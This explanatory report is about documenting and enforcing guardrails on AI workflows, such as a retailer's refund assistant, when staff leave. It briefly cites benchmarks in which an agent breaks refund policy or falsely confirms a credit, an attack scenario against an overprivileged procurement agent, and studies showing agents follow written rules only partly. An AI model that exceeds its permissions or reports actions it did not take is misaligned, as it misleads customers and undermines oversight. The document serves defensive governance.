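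The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is also voluntary and offers no certificate. The 2023 version recommends that organisations keep an inventory of AI systems, document who is responsible for what, define how people oversee the systems, and plan how to retire them safely. The framework seems to have some influence, since 37% of respondents in the Zenity-financed survey named it among those that most affect how they govern agents. But if the 21% in the Token-financed survey is roughly right, its advice on retiring systems has had much less effect than its reputation suggests.

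In guidance that the NSA (2026) announced on 30 April, six agencies ask organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. They recommend clear objectives with explicit "do-not-do" rules, which is close to what a workflow card contains. They also say that the people who design or run a system, not the agent, should decide when it needs human approval. Finally, they recommend sorting an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

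Their advice is mainly about attackers and misbehaving agents, and it doesn't cover staff leaving, but one of its invented scenarios fits the problem. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only on the day it starts running. Other agents come to rely on its output, and an attacker who gets into a minor connected tool can then change contracts and approve payments. A company can end up in the same position without an attacker, when the one person who knew why the agent had such access leaves and her successor assumes that somebody approved it.

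The guidance also says that organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many companies already use it for more than that. Under the guidance, the right response to some entries in the inventory is to take the task away from the agent. If the retailer discovers an agent that rejects applicants by itself, for example, even a well-written card would mostly describe something the agent shouldn't be doing.

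### Scoring what a departure would cost

After completing the inventory and identifying its legal duties, the retailer still has to prioritise the remaining work. Nuclear power stations have faced a similar problem for years as engineers with rare knowledge retire. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes their method in its 2017 report, *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*. Managers give each employee one score from 1 to 5 based on when the person expects to leave, and another from 1 to 5 based on how critical their knowledge is and how hard it would be to replace. They then multiply the two scores.

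| Score | Expected departure | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This calendar year or the next fiscal year | Critical, unique and undocumented; no replacement ready; 3–5 years to train one |
| 4 | Third calendar year from now | Critical, with some documents or some duplication at other sites; 2–4 years |
| 3 | Fourth calendar year | Important, but documented or shared with colleagues; 1–2 years |
| 2 | Fifth calendar year | Clear, current procedures exist; under a year |
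| 1 | Sixth calendar year or later | Common; new recruits need little extra training |

If the product is 20 to 25, managers should act immediately, including by planning how to capture what the person knows. At 16 to 19, they should plan how and when to replace the person. At 10 to 15, they should consider how they will fill the position in the future, and at 9 or below, they only need to note what the position does and whether the person will need to be replaced.

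The retailer can score workflows instead of employees by basing each workflow's score on the person whose departure would disrupt it most. It should shorten the training times, since learning to handle refunds takes less than five years. Suppose it had done this earlier, when the person who built the refund assistant expected to leave in the third calendar year from then.

| Workflow | Departure | Knowledge | Product |
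|---|---|---|---|
| Refund assistant | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Meeting summaries | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Job-applicant screening | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The refund assistant ranks first because only its builder knows the guardrails and she has a leaving date in mind. Her departure score is now 5, which brings the product to 25. The person who set up the meeting summaries is leaving just as soon, but any colleague could set them up again in an afternoon. The HR analyst behind the screening system knows things about it that nobody else does, but plans to stay for years.

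The IAEA warns that managers tend to score their best performers as irreplaceable and recommends that the management team review the scores together. This also matters for the refund assistant's clerks, since the fastest of them may know nothing beyond the instructions.

There is clearer evidence of how widely the method is used than of how well it works. The Tennessee Valley Authority applied it at three nuclear plants and its head office, and the IAEA says that it has proved useful elsewhere. But the report doesn't compare plants with and without it. The report proposes measuring success partly by whether a plant carries out more than 80% of its knowledge retention plans, which would show diligence but not whether successors made fewer mistakes. The IAEA concedes that implementation is often a weak point.

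The departure score probably transfers worst. Engineers near retirement can name a date years ahead, but a 30-year-old customer service analyst may get a better offer and leave within weeks. The retailer could instead score how likely each person is to leave, but the scores would rest on managers' guesses, and an employee who found out she had been given a 5 might start looking for another job. For a small team, it is probably better to score the knowledge alone, assume that anyone could leave, and use known departure dates only to decide whom to interview first.

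### When harm or the law outranks the score

Because the two scores are multiplied, a low departure score limits the total, however high the other score is. Of the 25 possible pairs of scores, only three reach the top band: 5×5, 5×4 and 4×5. The second band contains only 4×4, since no two scores multiply to 17, 18 or 19. A workflow whose key person plans to leave in the fifth calendar year cannot score above 10, even if a mistake in it would deny hundreds of applicants a fair hearing.

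The IAEA partly corrects for this by advising a retention plan for anyone with a knowledge score of 5, whatever the departure date. That would cover the retailer's screening system, but not if the HR analyst had a well-informed colleague. The knowledge score might then be 2 and the product 4, the same as for the meeting summaries, even though a badly run screening process could harm applicants just as much as before.

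Part of the trouble is that the knowledge scale combines several things. Its top score is for knowledge that is unique, undocumented and could significantly affect safety or reliability. These traits often occur together in a power station but often don't in an office, where a screening workflow can be easy to learn and still do serious harm. The IAEA's table includes no guidance for managers on what to do when one part of the description fits a 5 and another fits a 2.

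Adding harm as a third score to multiply does not solve this, because a dangerous workflow would still move down the list if the person who runs it is unlikely to leave. If the screening system gets 1 for departure, 2 for knowledge and 5 for harm, the product is 10 out of a possible 125. Meeting summaries, with scores of 5, 3 and 1, get 15 and rank higher.

Harm and legal duty therefore have to override the product. The retailer should document any workflow for which the law requires instructions or competent oversight, and any workflow in which a plausible mistake could seriously hurt someone or would be hard to undo. It can use the product to order the rest. Because the rule leaves room for judgement, a manager who wants her own project done first will be tempted to call it dangerous. Asking her to write down who would be hurt, how, and whether the company could put it right should filter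 out most such claims.

An override means a workflow must have a card soon, but not necessarily before every other workflow. The refund assistant also qualifies for an override, because its builder's habit of pulling injury complaints out of the queue protects customers from faulty products. She is about to leave, unlike the HR analyst, so the retailer should interview her this week. The screening system comes next, well before December 2027, because applicants can lose a job to an unfair filter whether or not Article 26 applies yet. The meeting summaries can stay as one line in the inventory, with a note that nobody may turn on emotion detection.

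## Drawing out the constraints and writing the workflow card

Suppose the builder of the refund assistant is leaving in two weeks. If her manager asks her to write down the rules, she will probably list the €100 limit, the line about headphones and some advice on tone. She is unlikely to mention her habit of taking injury complaints out of the queue. *Developing and preliminary testing of temporal occlusion decision scenarios in dynamic contexts*, a paper on using cut-off scenarios to study judgement, argues that practical know-how has to be extracted by "other means than just asking".

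### Interviewing the builder

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what skilled people notice and decide as they work. One of them, the critical decision method, starts with a difficult case that the expert handled. The interviewer goes through the case with her several times, first to establish the order of events, then to find the points where she could have acted differently, and finally to ask what she would have done if the facts had changed. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, a systematic review, includes 35 studies of how experts manage a particular clinical situation. Of these, 31 used interviews and 23 used the critical decision method. This popularity suggests that the method is practical, but it doesn't show that the method recovers more than a good conversation would.

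Surgeons have a similar procedure for deciding how to assess an operation. Under the *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, interviewers go through the operation step by step. They ask experts for missing information, examples of good and bad performance, and errors they have made or seen. They also ask which step matters most and how the necessary skills might change. The process typically involves more than 15 experts and takes three to six months. The retailer has one expert and two weeks, but it can ask much the same questions.

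The interviewer could open five or six real refund cases, including a draft the builder rejected and a case that went wrong, and ask:

- What did you look at first, and what would have made you stop?
- What would you have done if the amount had been €400, or if the customer had written that his child was ill?
- What do you do before or after this that isn't in the instructions?
- Which other systems or teams do you rely on to prevent mistakes?
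- Who has asked you for an exception, and what did you tell them?
- What would a careless temp get wrong in the first week?

The question about other systems may bring up the payment system's block on second refunds. OpenAI's *AI workflow starter worksheet* (2026) is for people planning a new workflow, but it has some further questions that suit an existing one. For example, it asks which decisions people must own and what could go wrong if the workflow "acts too broadly".

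Even a thorough interview about drafts could miss the injury complaints, because the builder removes those messages before the AI drafts anything. A colleague who sat beside her for one morning would see her do it, and her sent mail would show her forwarding the messages to the product safety team. The interviewer should spend a morning with the clerks too, because the clerk with nine years in the job knows about linked claims for missing parcels, which the builder may not.

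### Looking through the records

Before the interview, somebody should collect old versions of the prompt, the current settings, the drafts that clerks rejected or rewrote, and any complaints about refunds. Anything nobody can explain becomes a question for the builder. For example, if the headphones line first appeared in the prompt in March, the supervisor's emails from that month may contain the reason, even if the builder has forgotten it.

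Some of this material may be in private accounts. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) surveyed 1,039 employed US workers. Of these, 60% reported having work-relevant information in AI prompt histories outside their work accounts, and 59% reported having it in personal emails or chats. The retailer should not search the builder's private account, so it should ask her to copy the relevant prompts into a shared one.

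A language model can help identify the constraints behind clerks' rejections of drafts. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that a model can learn from experts' decisions and describe the knowledge behind them in ordinary language. The retailer might give an approved model 200 rejected drafts and ask it to propose rules that would explain the rejections.

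The builder should then review the proposals, because some will reflect coincidences. If one strict clerk worked most Fridays, the model might propose a rule about Fridays. Other proposals may accurately describe a bad habit, such as refusing customers who write in poor English, which the retailer should end rather than document. The builder still has to supply the reason for each proposal she confirms.

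### Turning expertise into an agent skill

Employers increasingly want AI agents, as well as successors, to use what a worker knows. An agent skill is a package of instructions, examples and sometimes scripts that an agent uses for a recurring task. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied whether workers would let their expertise be turned into an agent skill. They recruited 61 full-time professionals in human resources, marketing, sales and management, and gave each a simulated task from their occupation. Salespeople, for instance, dealt with a customer who wanted a bigger discount than they were authorized to approve.

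Each participant described how they would handle the situation, explained their reasoning, and then answered two simulated coworkers who asked what to do and why. A language model turned these materials into separate points of factual, procedural or conditional knowledge, which the participants could correct or delete. Finally, they decided whether to let others in an organisation reuse the material. The researchers had randomly assigned each participant either human professionals or AI systems as the intended users.

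The retailer could use this procedure for its interview. The coworkers' questions are useful because people explain more when a colleague doesn't follow. Sorting the answers into facts, steps and conditions also helps, because many guardrails are conditional. For example, if a customer mentions an injury, the message goes to product safety. An interviewer who has thirty facts and steps but only two conditions has probably not asked enough about exceptions.

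The study provides less evidence about how good the extracted knowledge was. Participants made few corrections, either because the model's output matched what they meant or because they didn't check it closely. Song and colleagues did not test whether another person could do the task using the extracted knowledge.

Their main finding is that participants were more willing to share in the human condition, where 30 of 31 allowed reuse (96.8%), than in the AI condition, where 23 of 30 did (76.7%). The difference is statistically significant, but it would have missed the usual 5% threshold if one more person in the AI condition had agreed. Results were broadly similar for a further decision about contributing to an actual public repository.

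Participants who allowed reuse by AI released their conversations less often (65%) than their written reasoning or task output (87% each). The pattern was similar among those sharing with people, and participants in both conditions worried about privacy and missing context. This matters for guardrails because the reason for a rule is often in a conversation. An email exchange about a customer wrongly suspected of fraud may explain well why staff remarks must stay out of replies. The card should give that reason without including the customer's name or the emails.

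### Why staff may hold back

One objection is that employees have little reason to hand over know-how that their employer can keep using without them. In Song and colleagues' study, five of the 30 participants in the AI condition raised the fear of being replaced, compared with one of the 31 in the human condition. Participants in the AI condition also expected to lose more of the influence that came with their expertise (an average rating of 4.07 out of 7, compared with 3.10).

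Cullen and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They showed workers one of two short videos about AI at work. Only one video explained that employers can use records of people's work to train AI systems. In their preliminary draft, workers who saw that explanation scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness to share what they knew. They were also less willing to write detailed documentation of their work, which a workflow card requires.

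Participants gave up nothing by answering this way, but a later version of the study, with 971 participants, put money at stake. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, 41% of those who saw the AI-training video turned down a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey data, compared with 25% of the others. Those who refused gave up money to protect survey answers, though, rather than a company's safety rules.

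The builder of the refund assistant has less reason to withhold what she knows. In Cullen and colleagues' model, workers withhold knowledge because sharing it weakens their position in later pay negotiations with the same employer. She is leaving, so she will have no such negotiations. Lack of time is more likely to be an obstacle, as is the drop in effort that Kuhn and Yu suspected among shop staff who had given notice.

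The clerk with nine years in the job has more to lose. If she explains how she spots linked claims, the retailer may add her method to the AI's instructions and decide it needs four clerks instead of five. If she says nothing, the card will still look complete. The retailer can require her to attend an interview, but it can't easily tell whether she has left something out.

The objection is probably weaker for limits than for skills. A list of cases the AI must not handle gives the retailer a reason to keep experienced people, but it also shows which cases the retailer could automate, so a cautious clerk may not be reassured.

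Song and colleagues' participants rated what would make them more willing to contribute, on a scale where 4 meant no change and 7 meant much more willing. In the AI condition, being able to review, correct, restrict or withdraw a contribution scored 6.03, and credit for reuse scored 6.07. Some participants preferred to stay anonymous, so the retailer should ask before putting a clerk's name beside a rule.

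An unlimited right to withdraw entries would be unwise for guardrails, because a clerk who resigned in anger could remove the rule about injuries. The retailer can reasonably let a clerk correct her entries and promise not to use them in her appraisal. It should also tell her before the interview whether an AI system will use her answers. It shouldn't imply that her job is safe unless it can promise that.

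### What the employer keeps and what the worker can take

*Expertise capture in workplace AI* extends the worker's objection, arguing that how feasible it is to separate her contribution from the employer's system depends on technical choices made long before she leaves. A clerk's correction becomes harder to trace or remove as it passes from a log into training data and then into a model. Deleting logs after 90 days does little to remove the correction if the company trained a model on them in the second week.

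The paper proposes three measures:

- Provenance, a record made as each contribution enters the system. It covers who supplied the contribution, its source and purpose, where it is stored, how confidential it is, and what the company later made from it.
- Extraction of separable contributions. A departing worker could take transferable methods with her, while client details and company procedures stay behind. For an AI agent's memory, the system would store the general lesson separately from the case that taught it. Whether a system can do this reliably is an open question.
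- An exit procedure. The company lists what the worker contributed and exports, deletes or redacts each item as agreed. It records whatever it cannot remove from a trained model, and then checks the result.

Employers also have legitimate interests, since they pay for the systems, owe confidentiality to their clients, and have a stake in their own procedures. Workers develop their judgement with help from colleagues and company resources, so the paper rejects any simple claim of individual ownership. Better records would also help employers. Without them, a company can't show that a departing worker's export contained no client material, and it may struggle to retrieve its own know-how from a supplier's product.

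In Cullen and colleagues' model, however, giving each worker ownership of her own work data can leave workers as a group worse off, because each worker who sells weakens the bargaining position of those who don't. If one refund clerk sold the retailer her methods, the other four would have less to bargain with. The model favours collective ownership, although it leaves out disagreements among workers.

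Most of this dispute is about methods of working, and guardrails are less contested. The builder could use her skill at wording refusals so that customers accept them anywhere, but the €100 limit and the headphones rule are the retailer's own procedures. So the retailer can let her take her general phrasing while keeping its rules and customer data.

Current platforms offer only parts of the three measures, but the retailer can start by adding a dated note explaining each change to the prompt. A note such as "Added because customers returned counterfeits in genuine boxes" takes ten seconds to write and would have kept the headphones line in the prompt.

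### Two published formats

The retailer now has interview notes and a pile of old prompts, and needs to decide what to write. OpenAI's *AI workflow packager*, published on the company's training site in July 2026, instructs an AI agent to assemble a 15-section package from a builder's material. *How Do I Share an AI Workflow With My Team*, from the training company Collab365, recommends a seven-element card that fits on one screen.

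| Matter | OpenAI's package | Collab365's card |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Who should use it and when; what it does and doesn't do | Purpose and non-purpose |
| Inputs | Required inputs and approved sources | Trigger, required input, approved sources, prohibited data |
| Method | Step-by-step instructions and the prompt or other AI asset | The instruction or a link to the assistant |
| Human checks | Review and approval checklist | Acceptance checks |
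| When to stop | Part of the section on support and escalation | Stop-and-ask conditions |
| Working without the AI | Manual fallback | Not included |
| Responsibility | Owner, maintainer, review cadence, change and version protocol | Result owner, workflow owner, review date |
| Benefits | Before and after, supported claims, claims not yet supported | Not included |
| Reason for each limit | No separate section | No separate element |

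The package's remaining sections are a summary and a message introducing the workflow to the team. OpenAI also tells users to supply known limits, exclusions and unsafe uses, although the package has no section named for them.

Both formats are examples of practice, and neither page reports testing whether its format works. OpenAI sells AI tools to businesses and Collab365 sells training, so both gain when more teams share workflows. Collab365 acknowledges that good documentation does not by itself make a workflow safe.

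OpenAI's instructions end with the sensible question of whether another person could repeat the workflow without its builder present. But the AI agent that drafts the package also answers this question, and it can't notice that the injury rule is missing when it never received the material containing that rule. Collab365's transfer test, in which a colleague tries the workflow without coaching, is more likely to expose the gap.

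The longer format is better suited to a workflow moving to another department, where nobody knows what to do if the AI is unavailable. It works less well for a clerk with a queue of refunds. At about 240 words a minute, she would need 17 minutes to read a 4,000-word package, and she is unlikely to open it again while a customer is waiting. Collab365's filled-in example, for turning a webinar transcript into a short recap, has fewer than 150 words.

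A short card can also leave out too much. If the retailer removes whatever clerks seldom need, it may first remove the guidance on injury complaints, since these might arrive only once a month. It should decide what to cut by how much harm the omission could cause, and keep anything that would change how a clerk handles a case. The workflow's history and the time it saves can go in a longer document linked from the card.

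### What one guardrail entry should contain

Neither format has a place for the reason behind a limit, so the retailer has to add one. A useful entry has six parts.

| Part | Question it answers | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | What must happen, or never happen? | A new clerk approves €140 |
| Reason | Why does the limit exist? | A successor deletes the headphones line |
| Consequence | What harm follows if someone breaks it? | A clerk treats a burnt hand like a late parcel |
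| Response | How do I avoid a breach, and what do I do after one? | A clerk who has overpaid keeps quiet |
| Enforcement | Does software prevent a breach, or must a person notice? | Everyone assumes that the system blocks large refunds |
| Authority | Who may change the limit? | The head of sales raises it for December |

US law requires chemical plants to write down much of this. The process-safety rule, which dates from 1992, covers sites that hold large quantities of certain dangerous chemicals. Paragraph (f) of 29 CFR 1910.119, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), requires written procedures to include operating limits, the consequences of deviating from them, and how to correct or avoid deviations. The procedures must also describe safety systems and the conditions that require an emergency shutdown. The rule still seems to be in force, since OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator,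 lists a June 2025 notice extending approval of the rule's paperwork requirements. The rule exempts retail facilities, so the retailer can copy it but doesn't have to comply.

In an office, the reason for a limit can differ from the consequence of breaking it. In a chemical plant they are often the same, as when a tank has a pressure limit because it may burst. If the builder explains that the €100 limit caps what any one employee can give away alone, the clerk who wondered about the €30 voucher knows that it counts towards the limit. If he also knows the consequence of a mistake, perhaps €20 too much given away, he can see that he should mention it to his supervisor but needn't stop the workflow.

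Such a rule does not ensure good entries. *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, an article by two consultants in Chemical Processing, describes faults that inspections keep finding, even at plants that have had seven to nine compliance audits. Some plants give the consequence of exceeding a limit as "process upset". Others name the safety device that will activate, such as a pressure valve, rather than the burst tank and toxic release it is there to prevent. The consultants give no counts, so it is unclear how common each fault is.

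Offices can easily make the same mistakes. A clerk learns almost nothing from "policy breach", and "the supervisor will reject it" describes a safeguard that may fail. She can see why the message can't wait when she reads "a faulty kettle stays on sale and burns someone else".

The consultants also recommend keeping operating limits separate from safe limits. A process might normally run within operating limits of 100–120°C, and operators correct it when it leaves that range. A safe limit marks the point beyond which running the equipment is considered unsafe. The retailer can make a similar distinction. A refund above €100 goes to the supervisor while other work continues, but if the AI drafts a reply using another customer's order, the clerks should stop the workflow.

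The US rule also helps when the builder has already left. If the original technical information no longer exists, a plant may reconstruct it during its hazard analysis, a structured review of what could go wrong. The team must include at least one employee with experience of that process, and one of the permitted methods is asking "what if" questions. For a workflow nobody can explain, the retailer could do the same with its longest-serving operator and somebody who knows the relevant law.

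### Entries that a stranger could apply

Interview notes tend to contain phrases that make sense only to people who already know the job. The retailer might find these three in its notes on the refund assistant, the applicant screening and the agent that sends claims to suppliers.

| Original entry | How a newcomer might understand it | Rewritten entry |
|---|---|---|
| "Review carefully" | Check the draft for spelling and tone | Read the customer's message before the draft. Compare the item, amount and dates in the draft with the order record. If they differ and you can't tell which is right, ask the supervisor before approving. |
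| "Keep a human in the loop" | Click "confirm" on the list of rejected applicants | A recruiter reads the whole application before rejecting anyone and records the reason in a sentence. If there are too many to read, leave the rest undecided and tell the HR manager. |
| "Escalate unusual claims" | Wait for a claim that feels odd | Hold the claim and ask the buyer if the supplier has its own agreed threshold, the batch has fewer than 50 items, or the claim exceeds €5,000. |

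The people who wrote the original entries probably knew what they meant by "unusual", but somebody in her first week can't apply the word because she hasn't yet seen what is usual. The rewritten entry lists facts to look for, an action to take and a person to ask. If two colleagues from other departments would still handle the same claim differently, the entry needs more work.

Precise entries miss things too. A strange claim for €4,900 from a large batch would pass all three tests in the last row. The card should also invite operators to ask about anything that worries them, and the person they ask should welcome the question. This invitation is useful alongside specific entries but is a poor substitute for them.

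### The refund assistant's card

The example below shows what the refund assistant's card might look like on the builder's last day. A real card would have names and phone numbers instead of job titles.

| Field | Refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Draft a refund decision and a reply for a clerk to check |
| Not for | Complaints about injuries; legal threats; any decision without a person |
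| Start | The duty supervisor has checked the morning's new messages for injuries |
| Permitted data | The customer's message and that order's record; no other customer's file |
| Checks | Message read before draft; item, amount and dates match the order; no staff remarks in the reply |
| Stop all drafting and call the owner if | A reply contains another customer's details; a refund or reply goes out without approval; a staff remark reaches a customer; the order or payment system changes |
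| Relies on | The payment system refusing a second refund on an order; finance tells the owner before replacing it |
| Decision on each refund | Clerk up to €100; supervisor above that |
| Workflow owner | Customer service manager; deputy: refund supervisor |
| Instructions | In the team's shared account, with a dated reason for every change |
| Anything else that worries you | Ask the duty supervisor before approving |
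| Next review | In three months, or sooner if a listed system changes |

The guardrails follow on the same card.

| Limit | Reason | If someone breaks it | What to do | Enforcement | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk approves at most €100 per order, including vouchers | No employee should give away more alone | A costly error or fraud goes unseen | Pass larger refunds to the supervisor; report an overpayment the same day | Clerk's check; no software block | Owner, with finance |
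| Any mention of injury, fire or electric shock goes to product safety | The product may hurt someone else | A dangerous product stays on sale | Forward at once; send no refund or reply until product safety answers | Supervisor's morning check, then clerk's check | Head of product safety |
| Opened headphones go to the supervisor | Customers returned counterfeits in genuine boxes | The retailer pays for a fake and may resell it | If already approved, ask the warehouse to hold the item | AI's instructions and clerk's check | Owner, once returns staff check serial numbers |
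| No staff remarks in replies | Remarks can be wrong or private | A customer reads that staff suspect him of fraud | Delete before approving; if sent, stop and call the owner | AI's instructions and clerk's check | Owner, with the data protection officer |
| At the third missing-parcel claim from one building in a month, ring the courier | Linked claims have used new surnames | The retailer pays for parcels that arrived | Hold the claim until the courier answers | Clerk searches claims by address | Refund supervisor |
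| The AI cannot pay money or send replies | A person must see every decision | Errors reach many customers before anyone notices | If it happens, stop and call the owner and IT | Technical block: read-only key and no sending rights | Owner, with IT |

The entry about missing parcels records the pattern the experienced clerk could describe, but she may notice others that she can't put into words. Clerks following the entry also have to search other customers' claims, so the retailer should confirm with its data protection officer that they may do this.

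Sales has no authority over the €100 limit, so if the head of sales asks a clerk to approve €250 in December, the clerk can point to the card and refer them to the owner. The headphones entry includes the circumstances in which the owner may remove it.

The card is more than 400 words long, about three times the length of Collab365's example, and probably won't fit on one screen. The retailer could keep the first table and the limits beside the queue and put the other five columns one click away. A clerk would then see the injury rule while working but might not open the explanation, so it is worth keeping the reason for at least that rule in view.

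## Deciding which guardrails the system must enforce

Clerks have to remember the €100 limit on the refund assistant's card, but the read-only key prevents the AI from paying out money even if nobody has read the card. The retailer now has to decide which of its other guardrails the system should enforce this way.

### Three places to put a guardrail

A guardrail can be text for people, such as an entry on the workflow card. It can also be an instruction for the AI, usually in the prompt or in an agent instruction file, a text file that the AI agent reads each time it starts work. Or it can be a technical block, which permissions or software enforce regardless of what the operator or the AI does.

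The retailer could use all three for the €100 limit. The card gives clerks the limit and the reason for it, the prompt instructs the AI to mark larger drafts for the supervisor, and the payment system blocks any larger refund from a clerk's login. On a busy day a clerk may forget the limit and the AI may fail to follow a line in its prompt, but the payment system will keep blocking larger refunds until somebody changes its settings.

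*LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a test case, much like the retailer's, in which a technical check blocks a refund. A customer returns a $989.70 tablet bought with a gift card and asks for the refund on a credit card. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's profile, but the AI agent agrees to the request. When the agent tries to issue the refund, a policy check stops it and returns the reason to the model.

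A block on payments doesn't cover what the AI writes, so by the time it stops a refund to a credit card, the agent may already have promised the customer that refund. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support task in which the user asks an agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer. None of the agent's tools can issue a credit, so a confirmation would be false. Similarly, the refund assistant's key stops it from paying €400, but the assistant can still draft a letter promising that amount, so a clerk still has to read the letter.

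Software can seldom enforce a whole policy. *LEANGUARD* (2026) turns customer-service policies for retail, airline and telecoms companies into 45 rules that software applies whenever an agent tries to look up or change something. The rules cover only the part of each policy that software can enforce at that point, and the rest remains text.

### Questions that decide the placement

The first thing to consider is whether the retailer can undo a breach. The harder the harm is to reverse, the less the retailer should rely on staff to remember the guardrail. It can absorb the loss if a clerk gives away €20 too much, but it can't take back an email once a customer has read that staff suspect him of fraud.

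A block also needs software that can recognise a breach. Software can easily compare two amounts, but recognising a reported injury is hard. A filter that looks for "burnt" and "hurt" would stop a message about a burnt-orange cushion and miss "my son's hand came up in blisters". A language model would do better, but then the retailer is again relying on an AI to follow an instruction. Some breaches leave no trace in the result. *CXBench* (2026) repeats an example from an earlier benchmark, in which an agent processes a return correctly but without the customer's explicit confirmation. Software that checked only the final refund would miss this. Software can also record that a clerk clicked "approve", but not that she read the customer's message before the draft.

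How often people have good reason to make an exception also matters. If the supervisor approves nine out of ten cases that a block stops, clerks will see the block as an obstacle and look for ways round it. A block that passes the case to somebody who can decide causes less trouble than a flat refusal.

Finally, the retailer should ask who can switch the block off. If the clerks' team leader can lift the limit by ticking a box, the head of sales will ask the team leader to do it in December. If only the builder has the administrator's password, nobody can correct a faulty block after she leaves. At least two people should have access to the setting, and they should be people who gain nothing from lifting the limit.

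For the six guardrails on the refund assistant's card, the answers might look like this.

| Guardrail | Can the retailer undo a breach? | Can software detect one? | Legitimate exceptions | Where to put it | Who can switch off the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot pay money or send replies | Often not | Yes | None | Technical block | IT, if the owner agrees |
| A clerk approves at most €100 per order | Sometimes | Yes | Rare; the supervisor approves them | Technical block | Finance, if the owner agrees |
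| No staff remarks in replies | No | Not reliably, but it can withhold the remarks from the AI | None | Technical block, then clerk's check | IT, if the data protection officer agrees |
| Any mention of injury, fire or electric shock goes to product safety | Not if someone else gets hurt | Partly | None | Text for people, with a filter that holds likely cases | IT, if the head of product safety agrees |
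| Opened headphones go to the supervisor | Often, if the warehouse holds the item | Only if the customer mentions the open box | None until returns staff check serial numbers | AI's instructions, then clerk's check | No software to switch off |
| At the third missing-parcel claim from one building in a month, ring the courier | Seldom | It can count claims by address | Common in large blocks of flats | Text for people, with an automatic count | IT, if the refund supervisor agrees |

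The system has to apply the €100 limit to the total of all refunds and vouchers on an order. Otherwise a clerk in a hurry can approve €140 as two payments of €70. This would also restore some of the protection the retailer lost when its new payment system began to allow repeated refunds.

The simplest way to keep staff remarks out of replies is to never give them to the AI. It cannot repeat a remark it has not received, whereas software that searches replies for remarks would miss a polite paraphrase. The drafts may get slightly worse, because the AI will no longer see useful notes such as "we have already promised her a replacement". The retailer could move such notes to a separate field that the AI is allowed to read.

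### Weighing breaches against wrongly blocked cases

Suppose the retailer handles 2,000 refund cases a month, 5% of them are above the clerks' limit, and clerks follow the written rule 98% of the time. The expected number of breaches is the number of cases, times the share to which the rule applies, times the share of those in which somebody fails to follow it:

2,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 2 breaches a month

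The 98% is an assumption, and a staff change is likely to lower it. If two of the five clerks are new, handle two-fifths of the large refunds and follow the rule only 90% of the time, they will commit four breaches a month and the other three clerks a little over one. A working block would keep breaches at zero whether or not the team included new clerks.

Blocks also stop cases they should let through. For example, the payment system might count the delivery charge towards the limit or read an amount in Swedish kronor as euros. If it wrongly stops 1% of the 1,900 smaller refunds, or 19 a month, at €4 each in staff time and annoyed customers, the retailer loses €76 a month. The block then pays for itself only if the average breach costs more than €38. Many breaches will cost nothing, because the supervisor would have approved the refund anyway, but preventing one fraudulent €900 refund would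 cover the cost of almost a year of wrongly blocked cases. Software that compares amounts should also have an error rate well below 1% once somebody has corrected how it handles delivery charges.

The calculation is different for injuries. Suppose 10 of the 2,000 messages a month mention one, and clerks catch 98% of them and so miss one every five months. A word filter that wrongly holds 3% of the other messages will hold about 60 a month, or 300 for each injury the clerks would have missed. If somebody can clear a held message in half a minute, those 300 take two and a half hours, which seems worthwhile to get a dangerous kettle off sale. It would not be worthwhile if every held message waited until the next day, or if the filter missed the same oddly worded messages as the clerks.

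### How often AI systems follow written rules

Most of the research on this is about coding agents, because software can check whether their code follows the rules they were given. It is therefore indirect evidence about refund workflows.

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025), the study Bakal cites, covers 2,303 agent instruction files. It found security instructions in 14.8% of them and testing instructions in 75.9%. The 14.5% in Bakal's preprint is the study's figure for files with performance instructions.

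Adding a written rule seems to change what agents do. In two projects, Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues compared code from before and after developers added a rule to indent lines by four spaces. The share of lines breaking the rule fell from 60.8% to 11.0% in one project and from 20.2% to 7.6% in the other. Results from two projects don't prove that the rule caused the drop, and the agents still broke it regularly.

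McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran a controlled experiment of 1,650 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code. A simple rule told the agent to begin every new or changed function (a named block of code) with a fixed comment. Without the rule, the agent wrote the comment in none of 1,669 functions. With it, the agent complied in roughly 60% to 68% of functions in the main comparisons. Compliance did not detectably change with the length of the configuration file (25 or 500 lines), the rule's position in it, the number of files, or the presence of a second file that contradicted the rule. For the rule's position and the number of files, the experiment could have missed effects smaller than about six percentage points.

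Compliance varied far more with the task, from 45% when the agent reworked an existing sidebar to 84% when it built a button. Within a session, the odds of compliance also fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function, although the decline was uneven and one task showed no overall decline. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and had not set out to test it. Even so, the retailer can easily start a new session for each refund instead of having the AI work through forty in a row.

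Moving a neglected rule to the top of the prompt would therefore probably achieve little, but rewording it might help more. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) reports tests of one rule written in four styles. Depending on the style, Claude Opus 5 fully complied in 64% to 78% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 5 in 17% to 72%. A retailer that switches to a cheaper model could lose a guardrail even if it keeps the same prompt.

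Agents follow instructions at similar rates in everyday work. Voria et al. (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared code changes by three agents with the instruction files of the same projects. On average, changes by GitHub's Copilot complied with 66.0% of the instructions the researchers could check, those by Claude Code with 52.2%, and those by OpenAI's Codex with 51.2%. Voria et al. consider even these figures optimistic because most of their checks were lenient.

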